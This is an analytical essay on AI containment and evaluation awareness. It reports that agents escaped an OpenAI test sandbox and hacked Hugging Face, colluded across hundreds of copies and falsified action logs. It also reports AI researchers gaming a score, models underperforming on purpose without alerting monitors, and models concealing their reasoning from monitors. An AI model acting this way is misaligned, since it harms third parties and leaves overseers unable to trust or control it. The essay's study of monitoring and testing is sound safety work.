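### A method that worked on one pair of models

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* used the same measure to test whether AI could find better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was an older Qwen model an eighth the size. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap.

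Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas. Each also got a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to begin. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. Without the different suggestions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less, though still almost three times as much as the humans.

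The 97% came from a set of chat tasks. When Anthropic applied the best method to tasks the AI researchers had not seen, it recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made coding results worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, in the system it uses to train its commercial models, and found no statistically significant improvement.

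Anthropic thinks this failure may be due to the limits of an early trial, which tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way. But it also says the AI researchers tended to exploit opportunities peculiar to the models and data they had. Any search that keeps whatever scores best on one pair of models will do this to some extent. Luck alone can also make a method look good. If 100 useless methods each had a random measurement error of about 5 points, the best would appear to gain about 12. Luck can't explain a rise from 23% to 97%, and the maths result shows that something real carried over. But a method can still depend on a feature of one pair of models that another pair lacks, and repeating the measurement on the first pair wouldn't reveal this.

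A team that strengthens a container until its current model can't get out is doing the same kind of search, and may end up with a container fitted to that model's behavior.

The AI systems doing the research also sometimes gamed the score. In maths, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher model and had the student model choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It warns that people may find later methods much harder to check, so AI systems that design safeguards will need oversight themselves.

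### The July 2026 escape

Containers had a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this, and Sol played a smaller part.

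OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand, but the environment had weaknesses that nobody had discovered. The validation may have been a good guide to what earlier models could do, but it did not hold for these models.

The agents were trying to pass a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would also check their methods. It did not, so they gained nothing by continuing. In 2016, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy described an imaginary Super Mario player that escaped for much the same reason, to get a high score.

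Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of three outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had falsified the record of its actions. The environment therefore failed two more of the 2016 requirements, that parallel tests should not communicate and that records should be trustworthy.

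In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI again on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the part of the system they had misused. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the date it gives for completing the rebuild.

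The agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company stopped them. This fits Barak's prediction that smaller escapes would come before a catastrophic one and that people might explain them away. It also closely resembles something Kokotajlo did not expect to see, a system that takes over a data centre and then gets caught, although the agents were cheating on a test and not trying to seize power.

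Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, began a test on 25 July. OpenAI says AISI identified 19 occasions on which models exceeded the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another lab.

### Missing safeguards or unchanged motives

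OpenAI attributes the incident partly to its models' behaviour and partly to the absence of safeguards that it used elsewhere. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the filters and automatic reviews that restrain them in public use. It also did not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It later measured a more than hundredfold drop in such behaviour under the settings its customers use.

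If this is right, what happened in July shows little about a container with all its safeguards in place. But OpenAI judged its August monitoring after studying the incident, and it had used hindsight to make the monitor in its investigation better at spotting this kind of behaviour. It is unclear how much the deployed system had also benefited. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the tests. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

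In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that developers can strengthen these environments, but agents will be much more capable in six months, and if their motives haven't changed, they will look just as hard for a way out. She wants companies and governments to develop a science of making models that aren't motivated to cheat, and to agree on minimum standards.

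Defenders will lose only if the agents improve faster than the defences, and defenders have AI too. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its containers continuously. The repair in early July failed almost at once, which supports Cotra, but the people who made it did not yet understand what the agents were doing, so it was a poor test of what a well-informed team could achieve.

Safeguards that change a model's motives also have to carry over to the next generation. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did (*GPT-6 Astra*). In AISI's simulations, however, Astra attacked software outside the limits of its task more often than Sol did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned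 supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Constantin (2026) puts Astra's overall rate of supply-chain attacks in those simulations at 29.2%.

The two tests differ in many ways, so their results don't contradict each other. OpenAI may have removed the behaviour in situations like those in July without removing it in others. If so, a developer who had only OpenAI's result would be too confident about the new model, just as OpenAI was about its test environment.

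### A network that held for one generation

A cleaner comparison of the same two models came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. The designers had not planted a way in, so a model had to find one they didn't know about. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a twelfth was lost to an unrelated fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

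Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If Sol had 12 independent attempts, its lack of successes puts its true success rate below about 22% with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, Astra's 11 successes in 11 attempts put its true rate above about 76%.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Astra's safeguards were switched off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra could hack a well-defended company. It is still good evidence that the generations differ, provided Sol had the same advantages. The tests measure breaking into a network rather than escaping from one, but much the same skills would help a contained system escape.

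Sol was one of OpenAI's current models in July, and by September AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra. A conclusion that models like Sol couldn't break into this network would have been correct but out of date within months. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). So even experts who had seen models break into earlier networks overestimated how long this one would hold.

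*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two models on other tests and reports large gains, but none close to a change from never to always.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite challenges | None solved | None solved |
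| Complete simulated attacks | 27% | 59% |

A steady improvement in a model's skill can suddenly change how often it completes long tasks. Suppose an attack needs 30 steps in a row. A model that completes each step 90% of the time will succeed at the whole attack only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), while one that completes each step 99% of the time will succeed about 74% of the time. A container that takes many steps to defeat could therefore hold almost every time against one generation of models and usually fail against the next. Researchers who record only whether the model escaped would get little warning of this, but they would get more if they also recorded how far it got.

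Sol failed on this network, but it had taken part in the July break-in with help from a more capable model and hundreds of other agents. The real systems may also have been easier targets than AISI's network. A developer who had tested Sol alone on the hardest network would have learned little about what it could do with other agents.

### How long a result lasts

AISI's earlier tests give some idea of how quickly models are improving. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to defeat, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 with the same computing budget. In separate security exercises, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

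AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's November 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded earlier projections.

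Suppose a container can withstand any attack up to *m* times as long as current models can manage. If that length doubles every *d* months, the container will hold for about *d* × log₂(*m*) months. A tenfold margin would last about 27 months at the older rate but 16 at the newer one. A hundredfold margin would last only twice as long. Over the six months that Cotra mentions, the length of attack that models can manage would grow by a factor of about 2.4 at the newer rate.

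This is a rough guide at best, because escaping may not get easier for newer models at the same rate as AISI's tasks. A container with an undiscovered weakness may have no safety margin, while one with a sound security proof may work indefinitely, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

A result can also stop holding even if the model stays the same. AISI found that giving models ten times as much computing for a task improved their performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The July incident mostly involved agents that used extremely large amounts of reasoning. Researchers who report no containment failures therefore need to state which model they tested, how much computing it had, how many copies were running and whether the copies could work together.

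Retesting each new model helps, but a model may escape during training, before it is tested. Containment during training therefore has to work on a system whose abilities nobody has measured yet. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began sending one another unauthorised messages during training, well before the evaluation that led to the break-in.

None of these systems is a superintelligence, so their escapes don't show that every container would fail against one. The July environment was fairly permissive, because the agents could install software through a service that had a connection to the outside. A commenter on Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't used a machine with no connections. That would have been much heavier containment, and it wasn't tested in July or December. But the escapes do show that an unrepaired environment like the one that failed wouldn't contain more capable systems either.

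### Could old safeguards have held a new model?

One proposal is to use this history for a back-test, the economists' term for checking a method against events that have already happened. Researchers would ask whether one to five years of work with only GPT-4o could have produced safeguards that would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in when applied to the much more capable models of July 2026.

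The researchers would develop containers, monitors and training methods using GPT-4o and no newer model. They would then freeze the designs, publish a forecast of how well each would work, and test them on the newer model in a simulation of the July conditions. The simulation would need impossible tasks, large computing budgets and many copies of the model, but no connection to real systems. AISI already uses language models to simulate an agent's entire surroundings, so that its actions have no real effects.

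Researchers would also need to run the newer model without any of the safeguards, because if it never tried to get out, every safeguard would look successful. Running it with the best current safeguards would show whether a failure came from using old methods or from a model that nobody yet knows how to contain. Repeating the exercise with models between GPT-4o and the newest one would show how large the capability gap could get before each safeguard stopped working.

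The researchers might learn very little from GPT-4o about which containers were strong. A model that gets through fewer than two of 32 steps would probably fail to escape from strong and weak containers alike, so the researchers would have to rely on human attackers or on theory. They might not see what drove the July escape either. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the environment became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and GPT-4o did not go through that run.

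Hindsight is another problem, since anyone designing safeguards now knows what went wrong in July. The researchers could use only designs published before a certain date, or they could give the work to AI models whose training ended before the incident. Claude Opus 4.6 would qualify, since it was already working on Anthropic's study in April. At that study's cost of about $22 an hour, 20,000 hours of research would cost around $440,000. Claude Opus 4.6 would still know about models newer than GPT-4o, so the test would not be entirely free of hindsight.

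If the old safeguards failed after a serious effort, that would be strong evidence against relying on the same kind of work to contain a superintelligence, because the jump from GPT-4o to the July models is probably much smaller than the one still to come. Success would be weaker evidence for relying on it. Even if safeguards survived ten independent jumps between generations, the chance of failure at each jump could still be as high as 26%, by the same 95% standard as before. There are few generations to test, and the jump to a superintelligence may be unlike any earlier one.

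A mixed result could help settle the disagreement over what happened in July. If old monitors caught the new model in time but old containers and training methods failed, that would support OpenAI's emphasis on the missing safeguards. If the old containers and monitors failed but models trained with the old methods stopped trying to get out, that would support Cotra's view that developers should concentrate on motives.

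## Whether systems behave in tests as they would when escape pays

A back-test of the July incident would share a weakness with most experiments on current models. The model could notice that the internet was simulated and act differently as a result. Containment experiments record what a system does when an escape would gain it little and researchers could undo the damage, but people want to know what it would do if it could escape permanently.

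Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A system that behaved well only until it had a chance to betray its overseers would depend on this ability, but a harmless model can have it too, and may behave oddly because it treats its surroundings as a game.

### Two reasons for staying in the box

If a system tries to escape in a fraction *t* of its runs, and a fraction *s* of its attempts succeed, it escapes in *t* × *s* of all runs. Three hundred trials without an escape suggest that *t* × *s* is below about 1%, but they don't measure *t* and *s* separately. A system that always tries and almost never succeeds could have the same record as one that could escape whenever it liked but almost never tries. In the first case, the record would stop being reassuring when a more skilful model arrived, and in the second, when something gave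 the model a reason to try.

Some experiments mainly measure either what a model can do or what it tends to do. AISI told models to break into its hardest simulated network, so the results concern ability. OpenAI built a test of tendency after the July incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol often exceeded its permissions and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Some containers depend more than others on the system behaving well. A sealed machine with no connections relies on the system being unable to get out, while a container that gives an agent a web browser and a company's files relies much more on the agent not misusing them.

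Evaluation awareness makes tests of what a model can do less unreliable than tests of what it tends to do. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. A failure is evidence of inability only if the model tried, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra seems able, when told to, to do badly on a test deliberately without alerting monitors designed to catch this. Tests of tendency are informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in the real situation.

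### Remarks, probes and steering

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect signs of the same recognition in the model's internal activity. With steering, they push that activity towards or away from the pattern the probe found and check whether the model's output changes.

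Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the three methods on open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested the probe on ordinary conversations and questions from an honesty test. Given one of each, the probe correctly distinguished them more than 70% of the time in all six models, using the place inside each model where it worked best. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some of this success may come from style, because test questions don't read like ordinary chat.

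The models rarely mentioned a test. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked 3,000 responses from each and detected no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than a random probe's. Yet steering the models towards the test-like pattern made them mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

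So models can carry a signal that distinguishes tests from real use without writing anything about it. If a model rarely remarks that it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Such remarks may also become less reliable evidence as models improve. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. In one test, Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately after learning that a monitor would read it. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic has begun examining its models' internal activity for awareness of testing that they don't express.

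### How often models recognise a test

The best recent figures for leading models count remarks, so they probably understate recognition.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the model voiced awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same tests and reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| The same tests, highest reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
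| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same simulated work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The real work on which the simulation was based | Several models | 0.76% |

The simulation used 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model write its own, with a language model imitating the tools. A judge (Sol) compared the real and simulated versions side by side and picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's awareness was much lower here than in Apollo's artificial scenarios, which suggests that building tests from real work helps.

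More capable models seem to be better at recognising tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often identify their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger open models are better at detecting tests, and that the improvement follows a regular curve. The comparisons of Astra with older OpenAI models also suggest this trend.

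Size alone doesn't determine how often models voice awareness. In the experiments by Heidari and colleagues, the largest model voiced any awareness in only 0.17% of its responses, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did so about as often as one four times its size. Training also matters. In one family of models, the internal signal was already present after the first stage of training, on raw text, and became clearer after developers trained the models on example answers.

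Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects half of its tests, researchers will measure a rate of 5%. For the measured rate to fall below 1%, it would have to suspect more than 90% of them. If models suspected tests only as often as they say they do, this awareness could roughly halve the measured rate of misbehaviour, but it couldn't bring a high rate close to zero.

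A patient schemer would follow a stricter rule, though, and misbehave only when it was confident that the opportunity was real. It wouldn't need to recognise any test, because doubt would be enough to make it behave well. Better-disguised tests would catch the first kind of model long before they caught this one.

Evaluators already discount some good results when a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But according to the system card, Apollo doesn't think Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model often voiced awareness of being tested and Apollo had little time for testing. Heidari and colleagues mention another case, from an Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict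 on a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

### Taking the suspicion away

If awareness is hiding bad behaviour, then suppressing the awareness should bring the behaviour out. The few published attempts give mixed results.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a built-in tendency to produce a marker in tests. Adding a line to its instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every set of prompts. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering the model's internal activity also worked less well than the line about evaluation. This is encouraging for researchers who want to suppress evaluation awareness, but the result apparently depended on the model accepting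 the line as true. A more capable model that had often seen the line in tests might learn to treat it as a sign of a test.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far models favour their own survival. Steering a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model away from evaluation awareness left its self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while steering it towards awareness cut the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. So this model behaves better when it thinks about being tested, but it seems not to have been thinking about that in the original test, where it mentioned evaluation in only 0.8% of its answers. The researchers couldn't steer two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the result may not hold for models that recognise tests more often.

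A single figure for evaluation awareness can also combine different beliefs about what the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, separated remarks by Qwen3-32B that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user was testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought its ability was being tested. To check whether these beliefs affected compliance, they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had contained none, and 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction. A team could therefore report that it had suppressed most evaluation awareness without having changed the part that matters for safety.

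OpenAI ran a simpler check on its coding simulation. Across all tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, so Astra was flagged 53% less often. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, the difference was about 57%. Voiced awareness is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's better record in the simulation, but unvoiced awareness still could. There were also too few flags for the exact percentages to mean much.

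### When a test makes a model look worse

Most people who discuss evaluation awareness assume that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Tests can also bring out behaviour that would be rare in ordinary use.

After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model doing the same kind of hacking exercise would compromise infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions of the production version of Codex, which encourage it to stay within bounds, instead of the lighter, generic instructions OpenAI gives to research models. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary in its technical report on the incident.

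The underlying model was presumably just as skilled in both settings, so most of the change must have been in what it tended to do. Someone who had seen only the research results would have badly overestimated how often customers would meet this behaviour. But the production results alone would not have shown how the same model behaves in a laboratory, where developers often remove the usual instructions and where the July escape began.

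Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. If half of 1,200 agents would attack an off-limits target, cutting the rate by a factor of 100 would still leave six. In July, agents re-established communication after one of them left a request for help that others found. Instructions also work only on a model that is inclined to follow them, so the finding provides little reassurance about a system with its own reasons to escape.

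The size of the effect also varies between models. OpenAI tested models on realistic office tasks with and without a policy, on by default for customers, that tells them when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Testing without the policy therefore overstated Sol's risk under default settings by more than a factor of two, but Astra's only slightly.

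Believing that nothing is real can also make a model careless. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only what it rightly believes to be fake, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real software.

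AISI doesn't yet know whether that is so, and it is cautious because in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that does harm only when it thinks the target is fake is still dangerous if it is sometimes mistaken. Anthropic has also taken misbehaviour in tests seriously. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

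### Misbehaviour on request

Some critics think researchers read too much into bad behaviour they set up themselves. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in their animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that people who study scheming risk the same mistakes.

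*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests in which one AI model, the auditor, runs the scenario for another. In one version, AISI instructed the auditor to get the other model "to sneakily sabotage the task". Sabotage under those conditions would show that a determined auditor can provoke it, but not how often it would happen unprovoked. AISI also ran a version without that instruction, and comparing the two is a good way to find out how much of the behaviour comes from the auditor's pressure.

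A model might also misbehave because it has inferred what the researchers hope to see. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives some support for this. Steering GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, towards sycophancy (pleasing the user) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. Models trained to be more sycophantic also seemed better at detecting signs of a test. So when a model recognises a test and misbehaves, a hidden plan is only one possible explanation.

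This criticism is valid for experiments meant to measure how often models would try to escape. Engels and colleagues told models to play the escaping side, so their games can't measure that. But staged cases can still test whether detection works, just as holding a match under a smoke alarm tests the alarm without showing how often houses burn down.

OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has a top severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, only false alarms and synthetic test cases have ever triggered that level. Without the synthetic cases, nobody could tell whether the lack of genuine alerts across 54,218 tasks meant that there were no such plans or that the monitor couldn't detect them. Carlsmith likewise suggests training or instructing models to scheme, because researchers who do this know what the model is trying to do and can account for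 it.

A monitor's failure in such a drill is more informative than its success. Astra could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, and there is no reason to expect it to do worse with a motive of its own. A monitor that catches every staged case might still miss a model that is really scheming, because that model would choose its own moment and method.

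### Generalisation without room for mistakes

In an essay on giving AI systems safe motives, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls the underlying difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He divides the situations an AI might meet into safe inputs and dangerous inputs, on which the system could cause a catastrophic loss of control if it chose to. People can train and test a system only on safe inputs, but they need it to behave well on the dangerous ones too. The first dangerous input is a critical try.

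Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless in itself, partly because the system only has to be safe in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. He divides what people would have to show into four parts, which differ a good deal in how much anyone can test beforehand.

| What people must show | What they can test in advance |
|---|---|
| The AI follows instructions on safe inputs | Most of it, as long as they can judge its work |
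| It isn't faking good behaviour on those inputs | Some of it, by studying schemers they have made or caught and by examining how the AI thinks |
| Its good behaviour continues on dangerous inputs | Only similar changes of situation that are themselves safe |
| Its instructions rule out seizing power | Most of it, by searching the instructions for loopholes |

He considers the second part the hardest, because a good enough schemer behaves just like a system with safe motives. One approach is to offer the system a fake opportunity, such as an escape route that leads nowhere. If this worked reliably, it would solve much of the whole problem. But like Yudkowsky and Soares, he doesn't think people can count on fooling a system cleverer than they are. Some opportunities, such as a world transformed by years of new technology, are also much harder to fake than to check. Tools that change a model's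 beliefs directly, instead of through a staged situation, might avoid some of these difficulties.

After catching a schemer, developers still have to produce a system that doesn't scheme. Training a model against their detector could merely teach it to get past the detector, so Carlsmith thinks it is safer to keep the detector out of training and use it only to check the result. Repeated checking can also select for models that hide better, though more slowly.

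For the third part, he imagines an AI that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout training, it could press a button to get more computing power, but it learned not to. Will it press the button when it meets its first Dolphins fan? Developers could learn a lot by keeping fans of several other teams out of training and introducing them afterward. If the AI leaves the button alone each time, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect it to act differently with Dolphins fans.

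The argument works because one team's fans are much like another's, but a system's first real chance to seize power may not be much like anything it has faced in safe conditions. Power might corrupt it, or new options might expose a weakness in its training that never mattered before. Developers can study mild versions of these changes, but Carlsmith thinks they could miss something important, and that the real case may always be partly unknown in advance.

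He therefore advises developers not to change two things at once. They should raise a system's abilities only while it is confined to safe inputs, test it thoroughly, and only then expose it to dangerous ones. Containment makes this order possible by keeping dangerous options out of the system's reach in the meantime. It also has to improve along with the system. Any long conversation with a human might be a dangerous input for a superintelligence that could manipulate people well enough, and if containment didn't keep up, researchers would eventually have no safe inputs left to test it on.
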